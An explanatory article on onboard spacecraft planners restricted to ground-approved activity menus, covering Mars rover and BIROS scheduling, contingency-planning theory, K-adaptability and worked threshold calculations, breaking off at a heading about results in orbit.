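# Spacecraft planners that choose only among activities approved on the ground

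## How spacecraft are commanded and what the ground can approve in advance

Operators on the ground run most spacecraft by sending them lists of commands, which the spacecraft then carry out on their own. Some spacecraft also have an onboard planner (some papers call it a scheduler), flight software that decides which activities run and when. An activity is a unit of spacecraft work, such as a drive or a set of images, with stated needs for time, energy and data. Engineers often restrict the planner to a menu, a set of options approved on the ground. They have designed or flown planners restricted in this way for the German fire-detection satellite BIROS, NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite and the Mars rover Perseverance.

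### Command sequences and contact gaps

Engineers usually control a spacecraft with a command sequence, an ordered list of commands that carries out an activity. They write and check it on the ground, and give each command either an absolute time or a delay after the previous command. Troesch, Mirza and colleagues (2020) point out in *MEXEC*, a paper on planning software for small satellites and other missions, that a sequence doesn't record why a command is there or why it comes when it does. Some sequences contain conditions, loops or responses to events, but their flexibility is limited. If something unexpected happens, the spacecraft often enters safe mode, a protective state in which it stops normal work and waits for instructions. It may then miss later tasks that it could have performed safely.

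*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes the traditional way to command a Mars rover. A master sequence covers one or more sols (a sol is a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes). It wakes the rover and shuts it down at set times, and it starts a sub-master sequence for each piece of work, which may start further sequences. Operators on the ground decide the order and timing of the work, the naps and the heating. Every Mars rover mission worked this way until Perseverance changed over in October 2023.

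A spacecraft has to follow its sequence alone because contact is intermittent. A satellite in low orbit can communicate with a ground station only while it passes overhead. If it photographs a fire, the team learns of the fire at one contact and can send new commands at the next, so any reaction takes at least two contacts (Wörle and Lenzen, 2013, *Ground Assisted Onboard Planning Autonomy with VAMOS*). At Mars, a radio signal takes about three to twenty-two minutes each way, which rules out steering a rover in real time, and opportunities to communicate are few. Operators therefore send a rover instructions for a whole sol or more at once.

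A sol is also some 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the hour at which the rover's end-of-day data reach Earth drifts around the clock. According to Gaines (2022), in *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner*, the data come too late to plan the next sol on a third to a half of days, unless the team lives on Mars time. On those days the team writes a plan for several sols and limits what the rover may do on the second, since nobody will have seen the results of the first.

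### Margin and the time it wastes

A plan written that far ahead depends on predictions, so planners add margin (extra time or energy) to cover what they cannot predict. A drive may take longer than expected over rough ground. Motors must be warmed before they can move, and how long that takes depends on the temperature at the time. Errors in either prediction also make the battery forecast less accurate. Gaines shows a run of 19 sols on Curiosity, NASA's older Mars rover, in which the predicted and actual state of charge (the energy in the battery as a share of its capacity) differed by as much as 20 percent. He also quotes a planning report from a later sol, when the team dropped one activity and shortened its weather observations to keep the predicted charge above the minimum. Because forecasts can be that far off, some such cuts may have been unnecessary.

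Earth satellites have the same problem with other quantities. Wörle and Lenzen mention the output of solar panels feeding an ageing battery, and the memory an image fills, which depends on how well it compresses. The ground scheduler assumes the worst case, so it leaves out images that would have fitted. The team learns of the spare capacity only when it reads the telemetry (the spacecraft's own measurements) after the next contact.

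When activities have fixed times, operators have good reason to leave generous margins. If an activity overruns, the next one may be cancelled along with everything that depends on it, and the team must then work out where the plan failed. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) report in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that operators chose durations long enough for this to happen in fewer than one plan in a hundred. As a result, Curiosity's sub-master sequences ended more than 20 percent early on average. Parjan and Gaines give the figure for activities as 28 percent. Both papers draw on *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, a case study of Curiosity's operations by Gaines, Doran and colleagues.

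A short morning on Mars shows how a rover uses its time. The order of events follows an example in *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024), an overview of Perseverance's planning system, but the clock times are only illustrative.

| Step | Planned slot, with margin | What happens under fixed start times | What happens if work may start early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preheat | 09:00–10:00 | 09:00–09:40, then 20 minutes idle | 09:00–09:40 |
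| Drive | 10:00–12:00 | 10:00–11:30, then 30 minutes idle | 09:40–11:10 |
| Images | 12:00–13:00 | 12:00–13:00 | 11:10–12:10 |
| Time left before 13:00 | none | none | 50 minutes |

The fixed plan succeeds, but the rover loses 50 minutes in two idle periods. It stays awake during both, and Reich and Chien (2025) note in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that merely being awake uses more power than the rover takes in. The team could not easily have used these periods because it did not know beforehand that they would occur. If each step may start as soon as the last one ends, all the spare time comes at the end of the morning, when the rover can sleep or do something else.

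Margin can also harm the measurement. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that cautious temperature forecasts and cautious preheat times together often left SHERLOC, an instrument on Perseverance's arm, operating beyond its ideal thermal state.

Letting work start early recovers a good deal of time without requiring the rover to choose among activities. The rover in the example does exactly what the team asked, only sooner. To do more with the 50 minutes, it needs another activity that the ground has approved.

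### Five forms of approval

Ground teams usually begin with mandatory activities, which the planner must fit into the schedule. *Enabling Limited Resource-Bounded Disjunction in Scheduling* (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2019), which studies scheduling for Perseverance, assumes that the ground has sent a solvable plan, meaning that at least one schedule includes all the mandatory activities and respects every limit. The ground can also give the planner freedom in five ways.

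The ground can approve a whole block of commands together with the conditions for running it. On BIROS, such a block is called a timeline extension, and it runs only if measured resources meet preset limits. People on Earth set every command, its timing and the limits, so the onboard software needs to do little more than compare measurements with stored numbers to determine whether the block runs. The harder calculation, how much to reserve for more important work later, is done on the ground.

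Alternative versions of an activity leave open how much of it to do. A switch group is a set of versions of one activity, differing in time, energy and data needed, of which exactly one must be scheduled; each version is a switch case. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a mosaic, a large picture assembled from smaller ones:

- a 1×4 mosaic, which takes 100 seconds
- a 2×4 mosaic, which takes 200 seconds
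- a 4×4 mosaic, which takes 400 seconds

The planner tries the largest mosaic first and, if that does not fit, tries a smaller one. It should never choose a size that crowds out another mandatory activity. The ground fixes the content of each version and the order of preference, and it can count on getting at least the smallest mosaic. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) reports that Perseverance's flight software has this feature but that the mission never switched it on. In a related feature, the expanding activity, the ground fixes a limit and leaves the length open. Gaines and colleagues give the example of a drive that continues until it reaches a set time or energy limit.

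An optional activity is an approved activity that runs only if time and energy allow. Moffi and colleagues describe mandatory work as "must have" and optional work as "nice to have". The team writes the optional activity in full and states when it may run. The planner decides whether to include it and chooses a time within the permitted hours. Skipping it is acceptable, whereas a switch group always requires one of its versions. The Spitzer Space Telescope used a simpler version of this scheme, without onboard forecasting or replanning. Troesch and colleagues describe how its sequences used relative timing, so that observations from a list drawn up beforehand could fill time that cautious estimates would have wasted.

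Approving only a goal leaves considerably more to the spacecraft, which has to work out the steps itself. On Earth Observing-1, the goal was a request to image a given target, and the onboard planner turned it into a plan. Software of this type needs a model of the spacecraft. In the system of Troesch and colleagues, each task is defined by the change it should bring about and the conditions it needs before, during and after it runs, and the planner looks for times at which no task violates another's conditions. People still decide the goals, the available tasks and the model, but the planner chooses the order and timing of the detailed steps. Operators may not see the final schedule before it runs, so they have to check the model as well as the commands.

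Finally, the ground can approve a rule or a template and let the spacecraft fill in the details. The BIROS design includes a command template for an extra image. When onboard software detects a fire, the planner inserts the time and viewing angle, then tests the result against resource limits. Troesch and colleagues use templates for unrequested tasks that the planner may add, for instance after another task fails. The ground fixes the form of the commands and the rule for using them, but leaves open the values and whether the template is ever used. With a template, the ground can therefore approve pictures of places that no operator has named, which it cannot do with a finite list of finished command blocks.

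Missions can combine these forms, and any of them can allow some freedom over timing. In the scheduling problem of Agrawal and colleagues, an activity has one or more windows, each with an earliest, a preferred and a latest start time. If a mandatory drive has a wide window, the planner must include the drive but can choose when it starts.

### Why engineers restrict the choice

In making the case for restriction, Wörle and Lenzen write that many operators see onboard autonomy first as a risk to the spacecraft's health and only then as a way to get more from the mission, and that they prefer behaviour they can predict. A fault in orbit also takes longer to notice and repair than a fault in a control room. If the ground has checked every option, the planner may still choose a less useful one, but it cannot issue a command pattern that nobody has examined. The European standard *Space segment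 operability* (ECSS, 2025) applies a similar approach to operations in general. It aims for onboard functions that keep an unmanned spacecraft operable in any nominal or predefined contingency situation, which presumes that people have identified the contingencies beforehand.

Restricting the planner's choices also keeps the software small. The BIROS planner was to run on the satellite's payload processor, where operators could change it only by uploading that processor's software again, so Wörle and Lenzen kept its code and calculations to a minimum. Perseverance's planner shares a 133-megahertz processor with some 90 software tasks, by Gaines's count, so it places activities one at a time in order of priority and does not move any it has already placed. Reich and Chien say this keeps a scheduling run under an estimated 30 seconds. Their team also developed a way to predict the planner's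 running time and tune its behaviour accordingly, but left it out because the gain did not justify the extra code and testing. Moffi and colleagues acknowledge that the planner is not optimal and may leave resources unused.

The third argument is that a wrong choice can do only limited harm. Agrawal and colleagues give the planner a minimum battery charge, and it rejects any activity that it predicts would take the battery below that level. If such limits and the planner's predictions are sound, a sol that goes badly should mostly end with a smaller mosaic or a skipped optional activity. Scientists worried instead that the software would interfere with their observations. Waldram recounts that the mission told them the planner adjusts times, while the science team controls the content and decides when an activity may happen.

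These arguments are stronger for the content of each option than for the schedule as a whole. Two activities can each pass every check and still interfere with each other. Because Perseverance's planner does not revise its placements, a large mosaic placed early could use up the time that a later mandatory activity needs, a problem Agrawal and colleagues set out to solve. Reich and Chien count between 5 and 55 scheduling cycles per sol in flight, about 16 on average, and each can produce a different schedule as durations, temperatures and battery charge vary. Their team had to represent an unbounded set of outcomes with a finite number of tests. A menu makes that job smaller, but people still have to choose which combinations to test.

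Simple onboard software still requires work before and after launch. Wörle and Lenzen acknowledge that a system like theirs needs more development and testing before launch than one run entirely from the ground. During the mission, the ground must keep preparing options and calculating their limits.

Whether a menu is worthwhile therefore depends on how much adaptivity it leaves and how much work it requires. Adaptivity here means the gain, compared with a fixed plan, from reacting to conditions found during execution. For example, fifty spare minutes produce no extra science if every approved extra activity takes an hour. The work consists of writing the options, checking them and determining how they interact, including options that the spacecraft never uses.

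## What theory says a short list of alternatives can recover

Researchers in scheduling, artificial intelligence and operations research have studied how much of the benefit of full flexibility a few prepared alternatives can provide. In most of their examples, the first alternatives add far more than later ones if the alternatives are well chosen.

### An imaging slot of uncertain length

Suppose a rover takes images after a drive, and the time left for imaging is equally likely to be anything between 100 and 500 seconds. Each second of imaging earns one point, up to a maximum of 400. The rover knows how much time it has when it starts imaging, and a run that would take longer than that earns no points.

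A fixed plan that is sure to fit lasts 100 seconds and earns 100 points. A fixed plan of 250 seconds would earn 156 points on average, but the rover would get no images three times in eight. If the imaging is mandatory, every menu therefore has to include the 100-second version. With full freedom, the rover uses all the time it has, up to 400 seconds, and earns 287.5 points on average. Adapting to the available time can therefore add at most 187.5 points on average to the safe plan.

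A menu of 100, 200 and 400 seconds matches the lengths of the three mosaics that Agrawal and colleagues describe. The rover takes the shortest version in a quarter of cases, the middle one in half and the longest in a quarter, for an average of 225 points. The menu recovers 125 of the 187.5 points, or two thirds.

| Menu, in seconds | Average points | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% |
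| 100/300 (best with two) | 200 | 53% |
| 100/150/200 | 181 | 43% |
| 100/200/400 | 225 | 67% |
| 100/233/367 (best with three) | 233 | 71% |
| 100/200/300/400 (best with four) | 250 | 80% |
| 100/175/250/325/400 (best with five) | 259 | 85% |
| Any length up to 400 | 287.5 | 100% |

If the team picks the best menu of each size, the second option adds 100 points, the third 33, the fourth 17 and the fifth 9. Each new option adds less because it fills only part of a gap between two existing ones.

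The choice of options matters as well as their number. The menu 100/150/200 does worse than 100/300, although it has more options. The rover has more than 200 seconds in three cases out of four, and no option on the first menu can use the extra time. Evenly spaced options work well here only because every length of time is equally likely. If the rover usually had about 350 seconds, the team would do better to include an option just below that.

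### Adding branches where a schedule is likely to break

A full schedule has many places where an alternative might help. Drummond, Bresina and Swanson (1994), in *Just-In-Case Scheduling*, developed a way to choose among these places for an automatic telescope that ran unattended. Each observation had to start within a window of time. The telescope had to search for each star and centre it, so nobody could predict exactly how long an observation would take. If one observation ended outside the next one's window, the schedule broke and the telescope stood idle while software computed a new one. Wider margins would have prevented these breaks but added idle time.

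The algorithm starts from an ordinary schedule and works out a range of finish times for each observation. In the paper's illustration, the first observation starts at time 9 and takes 10 units, give or take 2, so it finishes between 17 and 21. The second finishes between 25 and 37, so the range grows from 4 units to 12 by the second observation.

For each observation, the algorithm then multiplies the probability that the schedule gets that far by the probability that the observation cannot start on time. The schedule is most likely to break at the observation with the highest product. The algorithm uses the scheduler to generate a new schedule to follow that break, stores it as a branch, and looks for the next most likely break. It runs in the hour before twilight, which leaves time for about fifty branches.

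Drummond and colleagues tested this on real observation requests, with a schedule of 116 observations. They simulated each version of the schedule 1,000 times, using durations measured at an observatory in Arizona. Without branches, the schedule had a 40 percent chance of lasting the whole night and a 40 percent chance of breaking 14 percent of the way through. With ten branches, it ran through 96 percent of the night on average. Adding more branches, up to thirty, brought much smaller improvements, while the number of stored observations kept growing in proportion to the number of branches.

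The researchers judge that the method works well when there is a real risk of failure, a few breaks account for most of that risk, and the new schedules are no more fragile than the original. The method suited their telescope because durations typically varied by only about 2.5 percent of their average. When they increased the variation in simulation, the schedules broke earlier. A rover's drive time depends on slope, soil and wheel slip, so the telescope result probably overstates how well the method would work for a rover.

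### Adding branches where they are worth most

The telescope study measured how long a schedule kept running, which is only loosely related to how much science it produced. NASA researchers found that this difference matters when they tried to transfer the method to Mars rovers. Their paper, *Planning under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (Bresina, Dearden and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 2002), points out that a plan is often most likely to fail late, when too little time or energy is left for anything else.

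Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues, in *Incremental Contingency Planning*, give an example with two activities and 20 units of energy. Each activity uses 5 to 15 units, and the plan earns its reward of 100 only if both succeed. The plan is most likely to fail during or after the second activity, but by then the energy is gone and no alternative could run. After the first activity, 5 to 15 units remain, so an alternative at that point might still achieve something.

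They calculate the gain from adding a branch at a given point as

$$\text{Gain}=\int_0^\infty P(r)\,\max\{0,\;V_b(r)-V_m(r)\}\,dr$$

Here *r* is the amount of the resource left at that point and *P(r)* is its probability distribution. *V<sub>b</sub>(r)* is the value the branch would earn from there on, and *V<sub>m</sub>(r)* is the value of continuing with the main plan. The branch adds value only where *V<sub>b</sub>(r)* is greater than *V<sub>m</sub>(r)*, and the rover should switch at the resource level where the two curves cross.

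In the example, suppose that consumption is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 units, and that an alternative after the first activity earns 30 points for at most 5 units. The main plan earns 50 points on average. The alternative is better only when fewer than 8 units remain. This happens 30% of the time, and the alternative then earns 15 points more on average than the main plan. The branch therefore adds 4.5 points on average, far less than the 30 it earns when it runs.

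The formula is hard to apply because finding *V<sub>b</sub>* requires planning the branch first. Dearden and colleagues proposed estimating *V<sub>b</sub>* by working backwards from each goal and adding up the resources needed to reach it. Their estimate ignores conflicts between activities and assumes that each activity uses exactly the expected amount of resources. They were still implementing the method when they published it, and they report no test of how good the resulting plans are.

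The timing of the choice also matters. Bresina and colleagues worked through a small rover problem in which the main plan is to approach a target, dig, back away and take spectral images worth 100 points. The rover can replace the spectral images with a photograph worth 10 points, or abandon the target and take a panorama to find other rocks to study. If the rover starts at 13:45, planning for the worst case leads to the photograph, which is certain to earn 10 points. The main plan earns nothing at worst, 32 points on average and 100 at best.

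They also calculated where a single branch would be most useful if the rover had 11 ampere-hours of energy. For starts between about 13:40 and 13:48, going straight to the panorama was best, with an expected score of 55 points. A team that had listed only the photograph as an alternative would have missed this option. For earlier starts, the best plans delayed the decision until the rover had done part of the work, because it could then better judge whether it could earn the 100 points.

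### Plans with at most k branches

Adding one branch at a time may miss a better combination. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012, first presented in 2003), Meuleau and Smith looked for the best plan among all those with at most *k* branch points. The plan is a fixed list of actions when *k* = 0 and can respond to every situation that might arise when *k* is unlimited.

The reasons given for limiting the list come from rover operations. Scientists and operators must be able to understand and change a plan, and they have little time to simulate it in detail. The rover's storage and radio link capacity are also limited.

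The algorithm tracks how many branches the planner has left. At every step, the planner either continues without observing the situation or uses one branch to observe it and choose what to do next. The algorithm first solves the problem with no branches left, then uses that answer to solve it with one, and so on up to *k*. The plan leaves a branch unused if it would add nothing.

One test problem is a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 10 points and opening the other gains 6. Listening takes away 1 point and indicates the correct door 85 percent of the time. Opening either door restarts the puzzle. A plan without branches cannot use what the player hears, so the best such plan is to listen at every step, which scores −3 points over three steps.

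The value of each branch point follows from the same numbers. With one branch point, the player listens, opens the door that seems safe and listens once more to fill the last step, for an expected score of 1.6 points. With two branch points on each path, the player can listen twice and open a door only if both results agree, which raises the expected score to about 1.86. The first branch point adds 4.6 points and the second adds about a quarter of a point.

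Finding the best plan takes a lot of computation, partly because a plan can branch on so many conditions. If a battery reading can take ten values, Meuleau and Smith's formula gives 1,022 conditions that divide the readings into two groups. If the planner can only test whether the reading is above or below a threshold, there are nine. On the tiger puzzle and a small maze, their algorithm was faster than trying every plan, but it was slower on a grid of 100 squares.

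### Fixing K complete plans

In operations research, the closest counterpart to a menu is K-adaptability, which Bertsimas and Caramanis proposed in 2010. The decision maker fixes *K* plans before knowing how conditions will turn out, and afterwards carries out the best one that is still possible. Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2014), in *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Robust Binary Programming*, write the problem as

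$$\min_{x\in X,\;y^1,\dots,y^K\in Y}\;\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\;\Big[\,\xi^\top Cx+\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\big\{\xi^\top Qy^k \;:\; Tx+Wy^k\le H\xi\big\}\Big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\xi$ is the list of uncertain quantities, such as prices or the energy available, and $\Xi$ is the set of values that the decision maker considers possible.
- $x$ stands for the decisions made in advance, and $X$ for the permitted ones.
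- $K$ is the number of prepared plans, $y^k$ is plan number $k$, and $Y$ is the set of all plans that could go on the list. Each plan is a series of yes-or-no decisions.
- $C$ and $Q$ are matrices (tables of numbers) that determine costs. The cost of the advance decisions is $\xi^\top Cx$ and the cost of plan $k$ is $\xi^\top Qy^k$, where $\top$ means that the list $\xi$ is written as a row.
- $T$, $W$ and $H$ are matrices that express limits. Plan $k$ is possible only if $Tx+Wy^k$, for example the energy it needs, is no more than $H\xi$, the energy available.

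The inner minimum is the lowest objective value among the prepared plans that respect the limits once conditions are known. If no prepared plan respects them, the value is infinite. The maximum is taken over all conditions in $\Xi$ and gives the worst case. The outer minimum is taken over the advance decisions and the *K* plans, to make that worst-case value as low as possible. With *K* = 1, the plan is fixed in advance. The planner has full freedom to choose after conditions are known if the list contains every plan in $Y$.

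Hanasusanto and colleagues prove that when only costs are uncertain, a short list of plans can match the worst-case cost of choosing freely among all plans. The list needs at most one more plan than the number of uncertain quantities or the number of yes-or-no decisions, whichever is smaller. With three uncertain prices, four plans are enough, even if thousands are possible. This is because free choice has the same worst-case cost as some weighted average of plans, and with three prices that average needs at most four plans. Under any given prices, the cheapest of the four costs no more than their average.

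When the uncertainty affects the limits, however, the decision maker may need every possible plan on the list to do as well as with full freedom to choose. Most spacecraft menus involve this kind of uncertainty, because the time and energy left determine which options fit. The proof of this result concerns matching that freedom exactly in the least favourable problems, so it does not rule out a short menu that recovers most of the gain, as in the imaging example.

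The worst case is also an odd standard for a menu of this kind. In the imaging example, the worst case is 100 seconds, when every menu earns 100 points, the same as full freedom. Longer options improve only the average, and Hanasusanto and colleagues show that matching full freedom on average can take a very long list. In their example, a planner faces independent yes-or-no choices, each equally likely to lose or gain one unit. With ten such choices, an exact match on average needs all 1,024 combinations, whereas their theorem shows that matching the worst case never takes more than 11 plans. *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Binary Programming* (2015), by the same three researchers, extended the approach to problems in which the probabilities themselves are uncertain.

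Their numerical experiments give some idea of how much one more plan helps. In one, a company decides where to build factories before it knows how demand will divide among its customers. It prepares two, three or four plans for which factory will serve which customer. With 40 possible sites, and no customer accounting for more than half the demand, the average optimality gap was 8.7 percent with two plans, 5.3 percent with three and 3.6 percent with four. This gap is the difference between the best solution found and a bound on what might be achievable. The solver ran out of time on all of these cases, so the gaps reflect its time limit as well as the small number of plans.

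Longer lists are also harder to choose well. With 15 sites, the solver finished every case within two hours when choosing two plans, 89 percent of cases when choosing three and 6 percent for four. *Approximation Algorithms for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this difficulty for uncertain costs, with bounds on how many plans guarantee a result within a chosen distance of the optimum.

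### What the models leave out

All three lines of work assume that someone has described the uncertainty beforehand. The telescope algorithm covers observations that run long or short, but not cloud or wind, which can stop an observation altogether. Drummond and colleagues relied on rescheduling during the night for those cases. The K-adaptability calculation includes only conditions in the set $\Xi$. If a rover's instrument jams, every item on its menu may need that instrument, however well the team spaced the items' lengths.

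The models also assume that the planner knows what resources it has left when it chooses. Suppose the rover in the imaging example always overestimates its time by 20 seconds. With the menu 100/200/400, it would start the 200-second version when it had only 180 to 200 seconds, and the 400-second version when it had only 380 to 400. Each mistake happens in one case in twenty and earns no points. The average falls from 225 points to 210, not counting any harm to later mandatory activities. A team can protect against this by requiring spare time before a longer version may start, but then the rover will sometimes skip a version that would have fitted.

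Another limitation of K-adaptability for spacecraft is that it assumes all the uncertainty is resolved at once. On a rover, the preheat time becomes known first, then the distance driven, then the remaining charge. Hanasusanto and colleagues could not extend their method to several rounds of decisions without the problem growing exponentially in size. The rover studies allow for later choices, but Dearden and colleagues assume that checking the rover's condition takes no time or energy.

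None of the calculations counts the work of making an option. Meuleau and Smith limit the number of branches because people must understand and test them, but they subtract nothing for each branch within that limit. In the imaging example, suppose that writing and checking an option takes work equivalent to 20 points of imaging. The third option, which adds 33 points, is then worth including, but the fourth adds only 17. If the team can use the same menu on ten sols, the work per option drops to 2 points per sol, and even the fifth option is worth including. Checking how options combine with the rest of the plan may take more work than writing them, and the checking can grow faster than the number of options.

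## Choosing among precomputed timeline blocks on the BIROS satellite

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed the timeline extensions for BIROS as part of its VAMOS experiment (Verification of Autonomous Mission Planning Onboard a Spacecraft). DLR's control centre in Oberpfaffenhofen prepares the extensions and calculates their limits. VAMOS needs only a projection of resource use and an order of priority, whereas the branching methods for telescopes and rovers need probabilities, and some also need a value for each result.

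Lenzen, Wörle and colleagues (2014), in *Onboard Planning and Scheduling Autonomy within the Scope of the FireBird Mission*, describe the aim as limited autonomy that keeps as many benefits of ground planning as possible, including quick responses to customers and software that is easy to maintain. Wörle and Lenzen report that DLR colleagues had earlier developed a similar way for BIRD, the predecessor of BIROS, to add images depending on cloud and on how well earlier images had compressed. BIRD was already in orbit and never received the software, so the idea remained untested in space.

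BIROS flew with a similar satellite, TET-1, in the FireBird mission. eoPortal's *BIROS (Bi-spectral InfraRed Optical System)* lists a battery capacity of 520 watt-hours and a peak payload demand of 160 watts for 20 minutes. Without power from the solar panels, that peak would use about 53 watt-hours, a tenth of the battery's capacity.

### Blocks, checks and templates

BIROS cannot insert extra commands into a timeline that is already running. The ground therefore divides the plan into self-contained blocks that can each run or not run independently. In an example by Wörle and Lenzen, the ground sends block 1 and two versions each of blocks 2 and 3, and the satellite runs 1, 2b and 3a. One version might contain the planned images and another might add an extra image. Versions can also send data to Earth in different orders, which helps if part of the memory is about to overflow.

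For each block, the onboard selector, OBoTiS (OnBoard Timeline Selection), receives an identifier, a time interval and a list of checks. Each check consists of a time, the memory address of a measurement and the highest value permitted there. OBoTiS activates the block if every measurement is within its limit and discards it otherwise. It never activates two blocks that overlap.

Suppose image-analysis software on the satellite finds that cloud covers a picture, and VAMOS deletes the picture. At the next check, the memory contains less data than the ground expected, so an image that would not have fitted may now pass. OBoTiS needs no input about the cloud, because the memory reading already reflects the deletion.

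A second component, OBETTE (On Board Event Triggered Timeline Extension), handles events that the ground could not schedule. If the analysis software detects a fire, it sends OBETTE the next time the satellite can observe the location. OBETTE fills in the command template for an extra image and calculates limits for the new block. OBoTiS then tests this block like any other. DLR planned to introduce OBETTE in a second stage, after the selection of ground-prepared blocks.

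### How the ground calculates a threshold

The ground scheduler turns requests for images into timeline extensions and calculates a threshold for each resource. Nobody has to invent the alternatives, because they come from the requests that customers have already made. The calculation has six steps:

1. Start with an empty timeline and sort the requests by priority, with the sessions for sending data to Earth at the top.
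2. Take the next request. Discard it if it overlaps a more important request that starts at the same time or later.
3. Set the decision time one second before the block starts.
4. Add the request to the timeline, project the use of each resource to the end of the plan, and find the smallest remaining availability from the start of the block onwards.
5. Add this availability to the projected value at the decision time. The result is the threshold.
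6. Keep the request's resource use in the projection for the next request, unless the request overlaps a more important one.

The second step discards a less important image if it would occupy the satellite when a more important one is due. But if the more important image then fails its check in orbit, the satellite takes neither, even if the discarded one would have fitted. When the more important image starts first, the ground can send both, with the less important one as a fallback. The sixth step leaves the fallback out of the projection because the two can never both run.

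In the fourth step, the scheduler adds requests even when there is no room for them. It deliberately overbooks the timeline, so the remaining availability can be negative. For a resource that fills up, such as memory, the threshold is

$$\theta=p(t_0)+\Big[L-\max_{t\ge t_0}p(t)\Big]$$

Here *t*<sub>0</sub> is the decision time, *p(t)* is the projected fill at time *t* with the extension included, and *L* is the limit. The part in square brackets is the smallest remaining availability.

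Suppose the memory limit is 100 units. The ground projects a fill of 60 at the decision and a later peak of 110 if the extension runs. The remaining availability is 100 − 110 = −10, so the threshold is 60 − 10 = 50. A conventional scheduler would leave the extension out because the projected peak exceeds the limit. The satellite may still run it if the actual fill at the decision is within the threshold.

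| Fill measured at the decision | Later peak with the extension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 95 | activate |
| 50 | 100 | activate |
| 55 | 105 | discard |
| 60, as projected | 110 | discard |

The ground cannot calculate a threshold in advance for a fire that nobody has predicted, so it sends OBETTE two profiles, which give the projected fill and the remaining availability at each point in time. OBETTE calculates the threshold by adding the two values for the decision time and subtracting what the new image will need. If the projected fill is 60, the remaining availability is 20 and the image needs 15, the threshold is 60 + 20 − 15 = 65.

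The onboard work is therefore two look-ups, a subtraction and an addition. The profiles take up memory, so they may have to be simplified on the ground. Wörle and Lenzen require the simplified values to be lower than the originals, so simplifying can only make the check stricter.

### Why earlier errors cancel, and when they do not

The threshold in the memory example depends only on what happens after the decision. Rearranging the formula makes this clear:

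$$\theta=L-\max_{t\ge t_0}\big[p(t)-p(t_0)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the projected growth in memory use between the decision and the later peak. In the example it is 50 units, so the satellite needs 50 units of free memory at the decision. If the ground had wrongly projected that 80 units would be in use at the decision, it would also have projected a peak of 130. The remaining availability would have been −30, and the threshold would still have been 80 − 30 = 50.

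The ground can therefore calculate correct thresholds without knowing how full the memory will be when a new plan begins. It also doesn't need to know which earlier extensions the satellite ran, because the reading already includes their effect. It sends one threshold for each resource in a block, whereas a full contingency plan might need a separate branch for each possible history.

However, the reading must be accurate. If the satellite measures 50 when the true fill is 55, it activates the extension and the peak reaches 105.

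A reading also removes uncertainty only about the past, so the ground still has to use cautious size estimates for images the satellite has yet to take. If the ground reserves 20 units for an image that compresses to 15, the spare 5 units become available only after the satellite has taken and compressed that image. Extensions late in a plan can therefore use more of the unused margin than early ones.

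The rule also assumes that resources add up, so a difference of 15 units at the decision is still 15 units at the peak. This assumption fails for a full battery, which cannot store any more energy. For a battery, the check is also reversed, and the charge must not fall below a minimum.

Suppose a battery holds 100 units and must never fall below 50. With the extension included, the charge projected on the ground is 70 at the decision, 90 after the next period of sunlight and 30 at the end of the night that follows. The last figure is 20 units too low, so the rule requires a charge of at least 90 at the decision. A full battery passes this check and, by the same arithmetic, should end the night at 60. But it has no room for the 20 units projected from sunlight, so it starts the night with at most 100 units, uses 60 and ends at 40 or less, below the minimum.

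The rule can also make the satellite discard an extension that the battery could support. Suppose the ground projects a charge of 90 at the decision, a full battery after a period of sunlight that could have supplied 30 units, and 60 at the end of the night. That leaves 10 units to spare, so the rule requires a charge of at least 80 at the decision. A battery at 75 would also be full by nightfall and end the night at 60, but the satellite would discard the extension.

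The ground could correct both errors by working backwards from the end of the plan. In the example with the unsafe result, the battery must hold 50 units at the end of the night and therefore 110 at the start. It can't hold that much, so the ground should not offer the extension. The onboard software would not have to change, because it would still compare one reading with one number.

Memory has the same problem when it is nearly empty, since a downlink cannot remove more images than are stored. Wörle and Lenzen write that the thresholds are correct whatever the resource's state when a plan begins. This is true only if the projection accounts for every time the resource reaches its physical maximum or minimum.

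### Priorities and late events

The order in which the ground handles requests determines how much each extension must leave for the others. In the memory example, suppose the 50 units of growth after the decision consist of 20 for work that will run in any case, 20 for a more important later image, and 10 for the extension itself, which is a less important image. If the ground ignored the later image, the threshold would be 70. At a reading of 55, the satellite would then take the less important image, and the later one would not fit because it would raise the peak to 105. With the threshold at 50, the satellite skips the less important image, takes the later one, and reaches a peak of 95.

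More important extensions have looser thresholds because they have to leave room for fewer others. Priority is strict, so no number of less important images can outweigh a more important one, however small the difference in importance. Dearden and colleagues, by contrast, would compare the expected value of each course of action. Strict priority means operators don't have to put a value on every image, but the satellite may skip several useful images to keep room for one that is only slightly more important.

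OBETTE can upset this order. Suppose the memory reading is 45, so the satellite takes the less important image. A fire then triggers a new image, which needs 15 units and has a higher priority than the image planned for later.

| Extra images taken so far | Peak if the later image also runs | Later image |
|---|---|---|
| less important image only | 95 | activate |
| fire image only | 100 | activate |
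| both | 110 | discard |

The satellite loses the later image because it has already taken one that mattered less. Wörle and Lenzen concede that this is an inevitable drawback of allowing low-priority extensions when more important events may still occur. Operators on the ground could reduce the problem by reserving 15 units for a possible fire, which would lower the threshold for the less important image from 50 to 35. The satellite would then skip that image at a reading of 45, unnecessarily if no fire occurred.

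A fire image can replace a less important block that has not yet started. OBETTE sets the decision time for the new image one second before that of the first such block it overlaps. OBETTE discards the new image if it would conflict with a more important block that has a later decision time.

All event-triggered images have the same priority in this design, so the ground needs to send profiles for only one priority level. With several levels, it would have to send more profiles, and a minor event could still use resources that a major event needed later. DLR was studying whether a dedicated chip could calculate the projections on the satellite. Wörle and Lenzen expected this to allow several priorities for events, or even continuous improvement of the timeline in orbit.

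### What happened in orbit

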